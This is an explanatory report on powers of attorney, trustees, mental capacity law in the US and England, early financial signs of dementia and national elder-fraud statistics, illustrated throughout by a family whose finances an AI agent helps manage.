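A bank can refuse if it knows that the power has ended, or believes in good faith that the document is invalid or doesn't cover the request. It can also refuse if Mark won't supply the certification, or if it has reported to adult protective services a good-faith belief that Mark may be exploiting Ruth, or knows that someone else has made such a report. It can refuse any transaction with Mark that it could refuse with Ruth herself.

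In return for accepting these documents, a bank doesn't have to investigate them. If it acts in good faith and doesn't actually know of a problem, it can treat the power as genuine and current, even if someone forged the signature. Ruth therefore bears most of the risk that the power is forged or no longer in force. A company with employees counts as knowing of a problem only if the employee handling the transaction knew. The act doesn't address transactions handled by software, so if Ruth has typed "Mark no longer acts for me" into the chat, it is unclear whether the company running the AI agent actually knows it.

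The duty to accept a power of attorney covers companies besides banks, but probably not the provider of Dana's AI agent. Ruth isn't the provider's customer, so it has no obligation to serve her. The duty has an exception for business a company could refuse to do with Ruth herself, and that exception seems to apply here.

If Mark persuades Dana's AI agent to pay from the joint account, the agent uses Dana's credentials, so the bank treats the payment as Dana's withdrawal and doesn't check the power of attorney. If Ruth later objects, Dana may have to explain the withdrawal.

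### Ending the power and going to court

Ruth can revoke the power at any time while she has the capacity to do so, and it ends when she dies. If the proxy is her spouse, his authority normally ends when either of them files for divorce. A document's age alone doesn't end the power, so one from 1998 may still be valid.

Revoking a power of attorney doesn't affect people who don't know about it. If Ruth tears up her copy on Monday and Mark, unaware, pays her plumber on Tuesday, the payment binds her. The same applies to a bank that deals with Mark in good faith. Ruth should therefore tell Mark, the bank and everyone running software on his instructions, preferably in writing. A new power of attorney doesn't cancel an old one unless it expressly does so. If Ruth signs one naming Dana and wrongly assumes that it replaces Mark's, both of them can act for her.

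Dana can't demand to see Mark's records, but Ruth can, as can a court, a conservator or a government agency that protects vulnerable adults. Mark then has 30 days to produce the records or explain why he needs up to 30 more. Keeping this list short protects Ruth's privacy. To compensate, the act lets many more people ask a court to review what Mark has done, including Ruth's descendants, her caregiver, anyone who shows sufficient interest in her welfare, and anyone Mark has asked to accept the power of attorney. Dana fits at least two of these categories. If Ruth asks the court to dismiss the case, however, the court must do so unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke Mark's authority. If Mark has broken the rules, he must restore what his violation cost Ruth, and state laws on financial abuse may add other penalties.

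A proxy's abuse reaches court only if someone notices it. In an Alabama case, a businessman gave his nephew a durable power of attorney, and the nephew secretly used trusts, deeds and a sham lawsuit to take nearly everything his uncle owned. Employees of the uncle's company alerted him. The nephew argued that his broad powers allowed all of it, but in 2013 the court voided his actions and awarded damages. An AI agent that sent Ruth a plain monthly list of what her proxy had spent would make such secrecy harder.

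### More than one proxy

Ruth could name both Mark and Dana as proxies. Under the act, each could then act alone unless the document required them to agree. NCCUSL discourages naming two because a principal who is still capable has twice as many people to watch, and after she loses capacity the two may compete for control of her money. Requiring agreement prevents that but slows decisions. The comments recommend one proxy with a named successor.

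Two proxies with independent authority could give an AI agent conflicting instructions that are both valid. For example, Mark could tell it to renew Ruth's insurance with one company while Dana told it to switch to another. If Mark knows that Dana is breaching her duties, or is about to, he must tell Ruth. If Ruth is incapacitated, he must take reasonable steps to protect her, and if he doesn't, he must pay for avoidable losses. But he has no general duty to monitor Dana.

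England and Wales have the opposite default. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, two people appointed without further instructions must act "jointly", so both have to agree to every decision. To let either of them act alone, the person making the appointment has to appoint them "jointly and severally". That person can also require agreement for some decisions, such as selling the house, and leave the rest to either one. If Ruth lived in Leeds and had appointed Mark and Dana jointly, an AI agent should not act on Mark's word alone, even to pay the gas bill. Under a purely joint appointment, if one of the two dies or can no longer act, the other loses authority too, unless the document provides for this.

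### Lasting powers of attorney in England and Wales

The English document is called a lasting power of attorney, or LPA. One type covers property and financial affairs, and another covers health and welfare. The person who gives the power is the donor, and the proxy is the attorney, who need not be a lawyer.

Before anyone can use an LPA, an independent person, the certificate provider, has to confirm that the donor understands it and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to make them sign. The Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency, then has to register it. Most US powers of attorney aren't on any register, so outsiders have trouble finding out which are still valid. An English attorney can give a bank a code to look up the LPA online. An AI agent could use a similar check, which would be better than trusting a scan attached to an email.

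The donor of a financial LPA can let the attorney act as soon as it is registered or only after the donor loses capacity. If Ruth chose the early start, under English law her attorney would still need her permission for any decision she could make herself, and she could revoke the LPA while she had the capacity to do so.

English law is stricter about gifts. An attorney may give reasonable presents to the donor's family and friends, including the attorney, on customary occasions such as birthdays and weddings, and may make reasonable gifts to charities that the donor supported or might have supported. The donor can narrow this permission but can't widen it. To make a larger gift while the donor lacks capacity, the attorney has to apply to the Court of Protection, which handles the affairs of people who can't decide for themselves.

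### Mark asks for $25,000

Suppose Mark tells the AI agent to give him $25,000 of Ruth's money. That is less than the $54,000 she paid in, so none of it would come from Dana's share. Ruth lives in a state that follows the act, and Mark's document gives him authority over all 13 general subjects.

That isn't enough, because the document must expressly authorize gifts. If Ruth left the gift line blank, Mark can't give himself anything. If she initialed it, he can make gifts to members of the family, including himself, because he is her son. A niece or neighbor who held the same document couldn't make gifts to themselves unless it also gave them permission to do so.

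The next check is the amount. Unless the document changes the limit, a proxy can give each person no more per year than the federal gift tax exclusion. The IRS (2025) kept the exclusion at $19,000 for 2026, so Mark is asking for $6,000 too much. The limit doesn't apply to Ruth, who could give him the full $25,000 herself and would probably owe no tax, though she would generally have to file a gift tax return.

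| Mark's document | Most that he can give himself in 2026 |
|---|---|
| All general powers, gift line blank | $0 |
| Gift line initialed, no special instructions | $19,000, less earlier gifts to himself this year |
| Gift line initialed, with permission for larger gifts to her children | $25,000 or more, depending on the wording |
| Any of these, but Ruth has capacity and objects | $0 |

Mark could get around the cap by splitting the money across two years. The exclusion rises to $20,000 for 2027, according to Kiplinger's *Gift Tax Exclusion 2026 and 2027*. He could take $19,000 on December 31, 2026, and $6,000 the next day, and neither gift would exceed the limit for its year.

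But both gifts would have to fit Ruth's objectives. If Mark doesn't know her objectives, the gifts have to be in her best interest, considering her property, future needs, taxes, eligibility for public benefits and history of making gifts. If the joint account holds most of her savings, $25,000 is 46% of them. In most states, a gift that size could also delay Medicaid coverage if she needed a nursing home within five years. Ruth might have wanted to help anyway. The $25,000 gift would be much easier to justify if she had given each of her other children that much toward a house and promised Mark the same than if she had never given him more than a birthday check.

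Mark could avoid the gift rules by calling the money something else. The act lets a proxy with authority over family maintenance keep up the customary standard of living of the principal's children. This authority has no cap and doesn't require the gift line. If Ruth has paid Mark's rent for years, he can probably continue the payments, but a lump sum to rescue his business wouldn't count as maintaining his customary standard of living. He is also entitled to reimbursement and reasonable pay for his work unless the document provides otherwise, but $25,000 for paying a few bills wouldn't be reasonable. An AI agent should look at what the money is for rather than rely on Mark's label.

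Before it considered the payment, the agent should ask for:

- the whole document, including the special instructions and the notary's page. A copy is normally as good as the original.
- proof that the person asking is Mark
- Mark's signed certification, under penalty of perjury, that Ruth is alive and hasn't revoked the power
- a record of what he has already given himself this year
- the purpose of the payment, with any evidence that Ruth has made or promised similar gifts
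- confirmation from Ruth herself, on a phone or account that neither of her children controls

While Ruth has capacity, the agent should not send the money if she clearly says no. If she freely says yes, the gift is hers, and Mark no longer needs to rely on the power of attorney. If she can't decide, the document can show that Mark has the power to make a gift, but an AI agent has no good way to judge whether this one serves her. It should decline to send the money and leave Mark to take the document to the bank, a lawyer or a court. The delay could hurt Mark if his business is failing, but a power of attorney exists for Ruth's benefit.

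Dana would also have to approve the payment, because the agent runs on her login. She stands to inherit the account, so she may well refuse, and her refusal might protect her mother. But she could also block Mark from paying Ruth's insurance premium. He would do better to ask the bank for his own access as Ruth's proxy.

### Proxies whom Ruth didn't choose, and trustees

Other proxies get their authority from a court, a government agency or the terms of a gift, and some of them do replace the owner as the decision-maker.

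| Proxy | Appointed by | Money covered | Do the owner's instructions still count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of a power of attorney | The owner | Whatever the document covers | Yes, and they prevail while the owner has capacity |
| Conservator, or guardian of property | A court | Whatever the order covers | Generally not, for that money |
| Trustee | The person who creates the trust, usually | Only what the trust holds | Yes, if that person can still revoke the trust. Otherwise its terms govern |
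| Representative payee | The Social Security Administration | Social Security and related benefits | Not for the benefits, but yes for other money |
| Custodian for a minor | The giver, usually | The money in the custodial account | No, until the child reaches the age set by state law |

A court appoints a **conservator**, which some states call a guardian, for someone who can't manage their property. The order may cover all of Ruth's finances or only part of them, so an AI agent would need to read it. Under the act, Mark's power of attorney would normally continue unless the court limited it, but he would have to account to the conservator as well as to Ruth. The older model law had let the conservator cancel the power. NCCUSL gave that decision to the court, partly to discourage relatives from seeking a guardianship just to remove the proxy Ruth had chosen. In England and Wales, the Court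 of Protection appoints a deputy instead. A deputy may not make a decision that they have reason to believe the person can make.

A **trustee** holds legal title to the money in a trust and has to use it as the trust directs. Many Americans create a revocable trust and act as their own trustee, with a relative to take over later. If Ruth moved $30,000 into a revocable trust with Mark as trustee, the law of most states would require him to follow her wishes for as long as she could revoke it. If the trust were irrevocable, she would have only the powers its terms gave her. Either way, being a trustee would give Mark no authority over the money she left in the joint account.

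A **representative payee** has a narrower role. The Social Security Administration appoints one when it decides that a beneficiary can't manage their benefits, and it doesn't accept a power of attorney in place of an appointment. The payee has to spend the benefits on the person's needs, save what is left and keep records. If Dana became Ruth's payee, she would decide how to spend the monthly benefit, while Mark's power of attorney would still cover Ruth's private pension. Dana generally couldn't keep the benefits in an ordinary joint account, because the account has to show that they belong to Ruth. An AI agent that treated the benefits and the pension as one balance would mix up the rules for each.

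In a **custodial account**, the money belongs to the child as soon as someone gives it, and the giver can't take it back. The custodian, often a parent, manages the account for the child's benefit, usually until the child is 18 or 21. If Ruth gave a grandchild $5,000 this way, neither she nor the custodian could later use it to fix a boiler. The custodian also wouldn't have to follow a 12-year-old's request to spend the money on a game console, even though the child owns it. In 2026 the Uniform Law Commission (formerly NCCUSL) approved a new version of the model law on these accounts for states to consider, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026).

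### May a proxy hand the work to an AI agent?

Mark might set up an AI agent of his own to look after Ruth's bills. The act doesn't mention AI, but it lets Mark pass his authority to another person only if Ruth expressly allowed it. He doesn't need that permission to hire help, since general authority over a subject includes the power to engage accountants, lawyers, investment managers and other advisers.

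Software fits neither category well. The act defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another legal entity, so Mark can't make a program Ruth's proxy even if she initialed the delegation line. He could in principle delegate to the company that runs the program, but a company that disclaims any fiduciary duty, as OpenAI does for its Finances feature, is unlikely to accept. The most natural reading, as under general agency law, is that the AI agent is only Mark's tool and every decision remains his.

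On that reading, Mark can have an AI agent sort Ruth's mail, flag a duplicate charge, prepare payments for him to approve and keep the records the act requires. He can probably also tell it to pay the electric bill every month if it is under $200, because he has made that decision himself. Letting it choose which of Ruth's investments to sell, or how much to give each grandchild, is much riskier. Mark would be handing over the judgment Ruth picked him for, and a court could treat that as unauthorized delegation or a failure to take care. In England, too, attorneys can get help with tasks but generally have to make the decisions themselves.

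Treating the software as a tool also leaves Mark more exposed to liability. A proxy who carefully chooses and monitors a human adviser isn't liable for the adviser's mistakes. The act gives that protection when the adviser is a "person", so Mark may not be able to claim it when his AI agent pays a fake invoice. He could argue that he had engaged the company behind the software, but he would still have to show that he had chosen it carefully and checked its work. Most states let trustees delegate what a prudent trustee would, without express permission, but they too must delegate to a person or company rather than a tool.

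Most states have adopted a model law called the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. It lets an email provider withhold the contents of Ruth's messages from Mark unless she consented, for instance by expressly granting that access in her power of attorney. General authority can be enough for other digital records, including the list of whom she wrote to and when. The law doesn't cover the money in Ruth's bank account, even if she banks online, so Mark's right to withdraw it comes from the power of attorney.

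Even if Mark has Ruth's password and could use it without asking anyone, he shouldn't give it to the AI agent. The digital assets law doesn't let a proxy impersonate the account holder, and it generally leaves the website's terms of service in force. The official power of attorney form also requires proxies to disclose their role whenever they act, by signing as "agent" beside the principal's name. An AI agent logged in as Ruth would hide Mark's role. The bank would record his decisions as hers, which could make it harder to establish later who had made a disputed payment. If Mark had his own login, he could connect the software under his own name, and the bank's records would show which payments were his.

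## When an owner's ability to decide is declining

Mark can't overrule Ruth while she can make her own decisions, so someone may eventually ask whether she still can. The law tests capacity one decision at a time, so the answer for one decision may not hold for the next.

### The test in England and Wales

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* begins with principles that bind anyone who makes decisions for someone else. Three of them protect Ruth's right to decide for herself:

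- Other people have to assume that she has capacity unless someone establishes that she doesn't.
- Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until every practicable way of helping her has failed.
- Making an unwise decision isn't enough to show that she can't decide.

Help with deciding can be as simple as larger print, a new hearing aid battery or a conversation after her nap. If she still can't decide, whoever acts for her must do so in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would work.

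Under section 3 of the act, a person is unable to make a decision if she can't do any one of four things:

- **understand** the relevant information, including the likely consequences of each choice
- **retain** it for long enough to decide
- **use or weigh** it in reaching the decision
- **communicate** the decision by any means, including gestures.

Retaining the information for a short time can be enough. If Ruth chooses a new boiler at noon and has forgotten the conversation by dinner, her choice may still be valid. It is harder to judge whether she weighed the information properly, because a relative who dislikes her choice may assume that she didn't.

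The inability must also come from how the person's mind or brain is working, for example because of illness, disability, drugs or alcohol, as Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains. Under section 2 of the act, nobody can establish the inability merely from the person's age or appearance. A court decides disputes about it on the balance of probabilities.

A bigger decision can require more understanding. In *Re Beaney*, a 1978 English case, a widow with advanced dementia had signed her house over to the daughter who lived with her. The judge set the transfer aside. He reasoned that a small gift requires little understanding, but that giving away one's only valuable asset requires as much as making a will.

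### Guardianship and supported decision-making in the United States

The US has no national capacity act. State law sets the tests, which vary with the type of decision. To make a will, a person generally has to understand what she owns, who would naturally expect to inherit it and what the will does. For a gift during her lifetime, the Restatement (Third) of Property also requires that she be able to understand how the gift could affect her own financial security and that of anyone who depends on her.

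Under older guardianship laws, a judge who found someone incompetent could hand every decision to a guardian, including those the person could still make. Reformers have pushed for narrower orders and for courts to try other solutions first. The Uniform Law Commission's 2017 model act, which Maine and Washington have adopted in some form, lets a court appoint a conservator for an adult who can't manage her finances even with supportive services, technology and help in making decisions. The court must also find that the appointment is necessary, for instance to prevent serious losses, and that nothing less restrictive would be enough. If reminders from an AI agent would get Ruth's bills paid, she shouldn't lose control of her money because she missed a few.

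In supported decision-making, a person makes her own decisions with a helper she has chosen, who gathers information, explains the options and helps communicate the decision. In 2015, Texas became the first state to formally recognize these arrangements in law, and many others have followed. If Ruth chose Dana as her supporter, Dana could go with her to the bank and explain a form but couldn't sign it for her, whereas Mark could under his power of attorney. English law has no equivalent formal role, but its duty to take practicable steps to help a person decide can require the same kind of support.

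Advocates developed supported decision-making largely for people with intellectual disabilities, whose needs may stay much the same for years. But someone with dementia will need more and more help, and eventually explaining the options may not be enough. A supporter can also steer a decision by choosing which facts to explain. Dana stands to inherit what is left in the joint account, so she may not be the best person to explain a gift that would shrink it. An AI agent that summarizes Ruth's options can influence her in the same way, and if it runs on Dana's login, its summary would draw on a history that is mostly Dana's.

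### Money trouble before a dementia diagnosis

Money trouble can begin years before a dementia diagnosis. *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2021) linked credit reports to Medicare records for 81,364 older Americans who lived alone, 27,302 of whom received a dementia diagnosis. After adjustment for age, health and other differences, 7.7% of this group had a debt payment at least 30 days late six years before diagnosis, compared with 7.3% of those without dementia. Just after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9% and 6.9%. The people with dementia also became more likely to have subprime credit scores, starting two and a half years before diagnosis. People with arthritis, glaucoma or hip fractures showed no such pattern before their diagnoses.

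*Dementia Harms Household Finances Years before Clinical Recognition* (Hsu and Nicholas, 2020) estimates a modest direct cost of up to $670 in credit card penalty interest and fees over the four years before diagnosis. Its data didn't cover bank account withdrawals, where losses could be much larger.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York released a far larger study in 2024. In the published version, Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, followed 2.4 million people, including couples, between 2000 and 2017. About 477,000 of them received a dementia diagnosis. The researchers measured how each person's record changed over time and used people without a diagnosis as a comparison group. Late payments became more common up to seven years before diagnosis. The table converts their estimates into people per 1,000:

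| Time | People late on a debt, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Baseline, six years before diagnosis | 76 |
| Five years before | 81 |
| Three years before | 83 |
| Two years before | 86 |
| The final year before | 91 to 98 |
| The six months after | up to 107 |

Credit scores also fell, by an average of 5 to 7 points in the final year, on a scale from 280 to 850. For people living alone, these effects were two to three times as large as those Nicholas and colleagues had found. Gresenz and colleagues matched people by Social Security number, while Nicholas and colleagues had to use details such as birth date and neighborhood, which probably made their results less accurate.

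Later research on savings and bank records supports this. NBER's *The Financial Impact of Cognitive Decline Before Dementia Diagnosis* (2026) summarizes a comparison of 2,312 people who developed dementia with 8,431 who didn't. The gap in average household wealth between the two groups started to widen about six years before dementia began, growing from about $30,000 to nearly $125,000 at onset. Lower earnings and medical bills were far too small to explain the widening gap. Stocks and other investments that need active management fell the most, while retirement accounts with tighter restrictions showed no relative change.

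Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity*, used a large British bank's records to compare 16,742 customers whose attorneys had told the bank that the customer had lost financial capacity with 50,226 similar customers. On average, the first group was spending on charity, insurance and household bills more often ten years before the attorney registered. Their spending on travel began to fall eight years before registration and their spending on hobbies seven years before, but their financial errors didn't increase until two years before. A family that waits for mistakes may therefore miss earlier changes, though a person can stop traveling for many reasons.

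#### Weak evidence about one person

These differences are convincing across thousands of people but are weak evidence about any one of them. In the table, more than 900 of every 1,000 people in their final year before diagnosis weren't late on any debt. About 2.8% of people aged 75 to 84 in the New York Fed sample received a diagnosis in a given year. If that were Ruth's starting risk, one late debt payment would raise it to only about 3.5%. The British signs are even weaker. In the five years before registration, customers losing capacity asked for about 0.002 more PIN resets a month than other customers, or about one extra reset every 40 years.

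A change from Ruth's own habits is more informative than a comparison with other people. Two missed bills are stronger evidence of decline if she has paid on time for 50 years than if she has always been careless, and stronger still if she is also getting lost on familiar roads.

### What an AI agent could notice

An AI agent with access to Ruth's payments and messages might notice some of these changes before her family does. Each sign also has innocent explanations:

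| Sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| The same bill paid twice | Ruth and Dana each paid it, the company sent two notices, or the software made the error |
| The same question asked repeatedly | The first answer was unclear, Ruth is anxious about the bill, or Dana asked it the second time |
| A missed bill | The card expired, the letter went astray, Ruth is disputing the charge, or she was in the hospital |
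| Several failed logins | A new phone, a changed password rule or poor eyesight |
| A large payment to someone new | Generosity, a debt, a romance or a fraud |

Health problems other than dementia can also affect how people handle money. Gresenz and colleagues found that people's finances worsened before a diagnosis of depression and, to a much lesser extent, before one of glaucoma, perhaps because people with glaucoma couldn't see their bills. An infection or a new medicine can temporarily confuse an older person. Several of these causes are treatable, so Ruth has good reason to see a doctor.

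When people share a login, an AI agent can't be sure that repeated questions come from the same person. If Ruth asks on Tuesday whether the gas bill is paid and Dana asks on Wednesday, the agent may mistake them for one forgetful user.

*The WALLET Study* suggests that asking people about their financial records is better than guessing from the records alone. Researchers reviewed the checking account statements of older people with early memory loss, then interviewed them about the patterns they had found. Using both sources let the researchers establish whether each person had lost wealth or suffered financial exploitation, and led them to reject the idea that people with memory loss simply lack financial capacity. An AI agent could likewise show Ruth the two payments and ask about them before it draws any conclusion.

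#### When automatic payments hide the problem

Automatic bill-paying removes some of these signs. If an AI agent pays every bill on time for three years, Ruth's credit record will show no missed payments for that period, even if her memory is declining. Gresenz and colleagues point out that ordinary automatic payments offer only partial protection, because someone in the early stages of dementia may struggle when the payments are interrupted, such as when a bank replaces a card after fraud. An AI agent could handle the new card, which would remove that warning sign too.

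Ruth should still have her bills paid automatically, because she could otherwise face late fees or lose her heating. But hiding her decline can harm her too. According to NBER, people who received a timely diagnosis of a memory problem recovered some wealth afterwards, while those with a late diagnosis or none kept losing it. An AI agent could keep a short record of the problems it handles, such as a duplicate payment it canceled or a reminder Ruth didn't answer. Ruth should be able to read the record and choose who else can.

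Having a second person look at the finances seems to help. Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive Health, Household Financial Decision-Making, and Intrahousehold Financial Spillovers* that dementia harmed people's credit earlier and more severely in couples who shared no credit account than in couples who shared at least one. Couples who share accounts may differ in other ways, and the study didn't cover mothers living with their daughters. The finding still supports going through the statements together, which Ruth can start while she is well.

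### Can software detect cognitive decline?

Researchers have tried to detect cognitive decline from speech, since people with dementia tend to pause more, repeat themselves and struggle to find words. Most of this research concerns diagnosis, not legal capacity. Mild cognitive impairment, for example, is a decline in memory or thinking that leaves a person largely independent, and many people with it can still manage their money.

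In *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood (2025) reviewed 54 studies. On average, speech tests correctly identified 80% of people with mild impairment and wrongly flagged 23% of people without it. Many of the studies were small, and their results varied widely. In one study of 43 people, the test identified only 44% of those with impairment.

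A test with that average accuracy would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose an AI company ran it on 1,000 older users, of whom 100 had mild impairment. The test would correctly flag 80 of them, but it would also flag 207 of the 900 healthy users, so about seven in ten alerts would be wrong. A dementia model based on survey answers had the same problem with real data. In *Construction of a classification model for dementia among Brazilian adults*, the better of two models detected 71% of the people with probable dementia and correctly cleared 70% of the others, but only a fifth of the people it flagged had the condition.

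Newer AI models haven't solved this. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, built a system that analyzes recordings directly. It misclassified 11% of cases in a widely used English dataset of speakers who either had Alzheimer's disease or were healthy. On new recordings from two Beijing hospitals, where it also had to recognize mild impairment, its error rate was between 36% and 49%, depending on what people were talking about. That is better than random guessing among three categories, which would be wrong two-thirds of the time. Training the system on several datasets and combining its answers from four speaking tasks reduced the error rate to 30%, which is still far too high for deciding who controls a bank account.

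Speech collected at home is also difficult to use. *PersonaDrift* (2025) explains that most existing datasets come from one-off interviews, so they are poorly suited to testing whether software can follow gradual change in someone's daily life. *Linguistic Markers in Spontaneous Speech* reports that speech recognition makes more mistakes with people who have memory problems. An AI agent could mishear Ruth and then treat the garbled transcript as a sign of her confusion.

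Detection from transactions is less developed. Trendl and colleagues reported differences between groups but not how often a system would be wrong about an individual customer. *Medication-Aware Financial Exploitation Detection for Alzheimer's Patients Using Edge-Aware Interaction Risk Modeling* (2026) explores whether an unusual payment is more informative when a patient has recently missed medication, but it used simulated data, so it can't provide an error rate for real customers. Gresenz's team also planned to study whether financial data could identify people who should have a clinical screening, according to Georgetown University's *How Financial Data Can Lead to an Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's*. Inviting someone to a screening is a sensible use of a weak signal, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment and some worry but leaves the person in charge of her money.

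### Ruth wants to send $8,000 to a new friend

Suppose Ruth has missed her water bill and a credit card payment. She now wants to send $8,000 from the joint account to Leo, a friend she met two months ago, for dental work. Dana is alarmed and tells the AI agent that her mother "isn't capable anymore".

Several facts support Ruth's choice. The law presumes that she can make it. The gift is about 15% of the $54,000 she paid in and would leave about $46,000 of her contributions. Ruth can explain the missed water bill, since the company had switched her to email statements that she never saw. If she has helped friends with large expenses before, the gift also fits how she has used her money in the past.

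Someone should still talk to her about it, ideally someone who gains nothing from either answer. The four abilities in the English act are a useful guide to that conversation, even in an American state with its own test:

| Ability | Supports her choice | Calls for more help |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | She knows it is a gift and what she will have left | She describes it as a loan, then as a bill |
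| Retain | She keeps the facts in mind until she decides, using notes if she likes | She loses track even with the figures in front of her |
| Weigh | She accepts that Leo may disappoint her, and wants to help anyway | She can't consider that possibility at all |
| Communicate | She gives a clear answer | Her answer keeps changing and she can't explain why |

An answer in the last column is a reason to try again in simpler words, with written figures or at a better time of day. If Ruth still can't follow the decision, she needs a professional assessment, usually from a doctor or psychologist with experience of financial capacity. The case for an assessment is stronger if the gift would leave her unable to pay for her care, or if the missed bills are part of a wider change in her behavior. In a serious dispute, a court makes the final decision. Leo could also be deceiving or pressuring her,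 but that is a separate question, because this can happen to people with full capacity too.

A capacity assessment is most useful before the owner transfers any money. *Late-Onset Erotomanic Delusions, Cognitive Impairment, and Ventriculomegaly in an Older Adult* describes a man with a graduate-level background in economics who had worked as a financial consultant. He sold his home and transferred about $200,000 while holding a fixed delusion about a romantic relationship. A screening test showed cognitive impairment, but nobody assessed his capacity to make the transactions at the time, and it couldn't be determined from his records afterwards.

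#### Her right to choose and her need for protection

The case for letting Ruth send the money is that it is hers, and she has the right to give it away even if that turns out to be a mistake. A 40-year-old who gives $8,000 to a new friend doesn't have to pass a test, and two missed bills are a poor reason to impose one on Ruth. At 79, she may value friendship more than a larger bank balance, and her children will benefit from her caution more than she will. Wrongly refusing would also humiliate her, might end the friendship, and would teach her to hide her plans from the people best placed to help.

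The case for protecting Ruth is that she may be unable to recover from this mistake. She can't go back to work to replace $8,000, and she may need it for care. Financial harm often begins before a diagnosis, so a presumption of capacity offers little protection to people whose decline nobody has noticed yet. Older people often underestimate their own decline, according to research by Mazzonna and Peracchi that Gresenz and colleagues cite. Ruth may also have spent decades saving so that she would never depend on her children, and stopping a gift she can't understand would respect that choice.

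Both arguments justify a conversation before an irreversible payment. If Ruth can understand and weigh the gift, the money should go to Leo, even if Dana thinks her mother is being foolish. If Ruth can't, even with genuine help, the AI agent shouldn't treat her request as a valid instruction, and any decision on her behalf belongs to a proxy or a court. A short delay would do Leo little harm unless the dental work is urgent.

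#### Why the AI agent shouldn't declare her incapable

An AI agent has neither the legal authority nor the evidence to declare Ruth incapable. It can't examine her, rule out an infection or check that her hearing aid is working, and on Dana's login it can't be sure that Ruth is answering. The best speech tests are wrong too often, and they are designed to detect a medical condition, not to assess her ability to make this decision. For the same reasons, the agent shouldn't certify that she is capable. Someone with dementia may chat fluently and still be unable to weigh the consequences of making a large gift.

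A declaration could also affect much more than the $8,000. If the AI agent saved "Ruth can't manage money" as a memory, it might start doubting her grocery orders. Dana and Mark both have a financial interest in her savings, and either could show the statement to a bank or a lawyer as if it were an expert opinion. But the statement wouldn't be enough to activate a power of attorney that starts only when she loses capacity.

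The AI agent can describe what happened without diagnosing anyone. It could tell Ruth that two bills were late, show her how much money she would have left after the gift, and offer to arrange a call with someone she trusts. It shouldn't send her private answers to Dana or Mark without her permission.

Dana can block the gift anyway by declining to approve it on her phone, but her refusal doesn't show that her mother is unable to decide. The AI agent should tell Ruth this and explain that she can still ask the bank herself to make the payment.

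## Who takes money from older people, and how much

Suppose Leo, the friend Ruth met two months ago, is a fraudster who disappears with her $8,000. If she complains to the FBI, the loss becomes part of a national total. If Dana takes $8,000 of Ruth's money from the joint account, that loss probably won't be included. Both are financial exploitation, the improper use of a vulnerable person's money. Some published totals cover mainly losses to strangers, and others also include losses to people the victim knows, so adding them together makes no sense.

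### Four national totals

Four US organizations publish widely quoted figures. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarizes the complaints the FBI receives about internet crime. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, collects fraud reports, and its *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) also estimates how much fraud goes unreported. Banks report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation* analyzes a year of these reports. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, worked with University of Chicago researchers on an estimate that AARP (2023) announced in June of that year.

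| Source | Period | Amount, people 60 and over | What it counts | Who took the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 2025 | $7.7 billion | Losses in complaints about internet crime | Mostly strangers |
| FTC, reported | 2024 | $2.4 billion | Losses in consumers' fraud reports | Mostly strangers |
| FTC, adjusted | 2024 | $10.1 to $81.5 billion | An estimate that includes unreported fraud | Mostly strangers |
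| FinCEN | June 2022 to June 2023 | $27 billion | Suspicious activity, including failed attempts | Both, with strangers in about 80% of reports |
| AARP | A typical year | $28.3 billion | An estimate that includes unreported losses | Both, with 72% of the money going to people the victim knows |

The FBI received 201,266 complaints from people aged 60 and over in 2025, up 37% in a year, and their losses rose by 59%. The average loss was about $38,500, and 12,444 people lost more than $100,000. Fake investments accounted for $3.5 billion and fake technical support for $1 billion. The FBI has no category for theft by a relative. Its "confidence/romance" category includes victims who believe they are helping family, but the standard example is the grandparent scam, in which a stranger pretends to be a grandchild in trouble.

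#### How the FTC gets from $2.4 billion to $81.5 billion

The FTC's adjusted figures show how much depends on guesses about silence. The method is to divide the reported losses by the share of losses that people are thought to report. It starts from a larger pool than the $2.4 billion, because it adds some FBI complaints and allows for reports that give no age. These are the approximate steps for older people:

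| Size of loss | Reported | Assumed share reported | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $34 million | 2.0% | $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $220 million | 6.7% | $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 or more, low estimate | $5.1 billion | 100% | $5.1 billion |
| $10,000 or more, high estimate | $5.1 billion | 6.7% | $76 billion |

The whole gap between the low and high estimates comes from the largest losses. The 2.0% and 6.7% reporting rates come from a study that compared customer records in nine FTC cases with complaints about the same companies. None of those cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so nobody knows how often people report losses that large, as the FTC acknowledges.

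#### What banks notice

FinCEN's $27 billion includes payments that never went through and can count the same money twice as it moves between accounts, so it isn't a measure of losses either. But it is the only one of the government totals that separates scams by strangers from theft by trusted people. About 80% of the 155,415 reports concerned scams by strangers, with a median amount of $33,499. The other 20%, roughly 31,000 reports, concerned theft by someone the victim knew, with a median of $23,762. Adult children were the suspects in nearly 40% of the thefts, or about 8% of all the reports. Professional caregivers were the next most common suspects.

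FinCEN warns that banks may notice scams more often than thefts. Two banks filed a third of all the reports, so their reporting habits strongly affect the results. Banks generally don't have to report suspicious activity that adds up to less than $5,000, so the reports could leave out a relative who takes a little at a time.

### Do people the victim knows take most of the money?

AARP's estimate suggests that people the victim knows take more from older people than strangers do, at $20.3 billion a year compared with $8 billion. The estimate combines FBI, FTC and FinCEN data, adjusts for duplicates, and then corrects for underreporting. The result depends heavily on this last correction, which is larger for thefts by people the victim knows.

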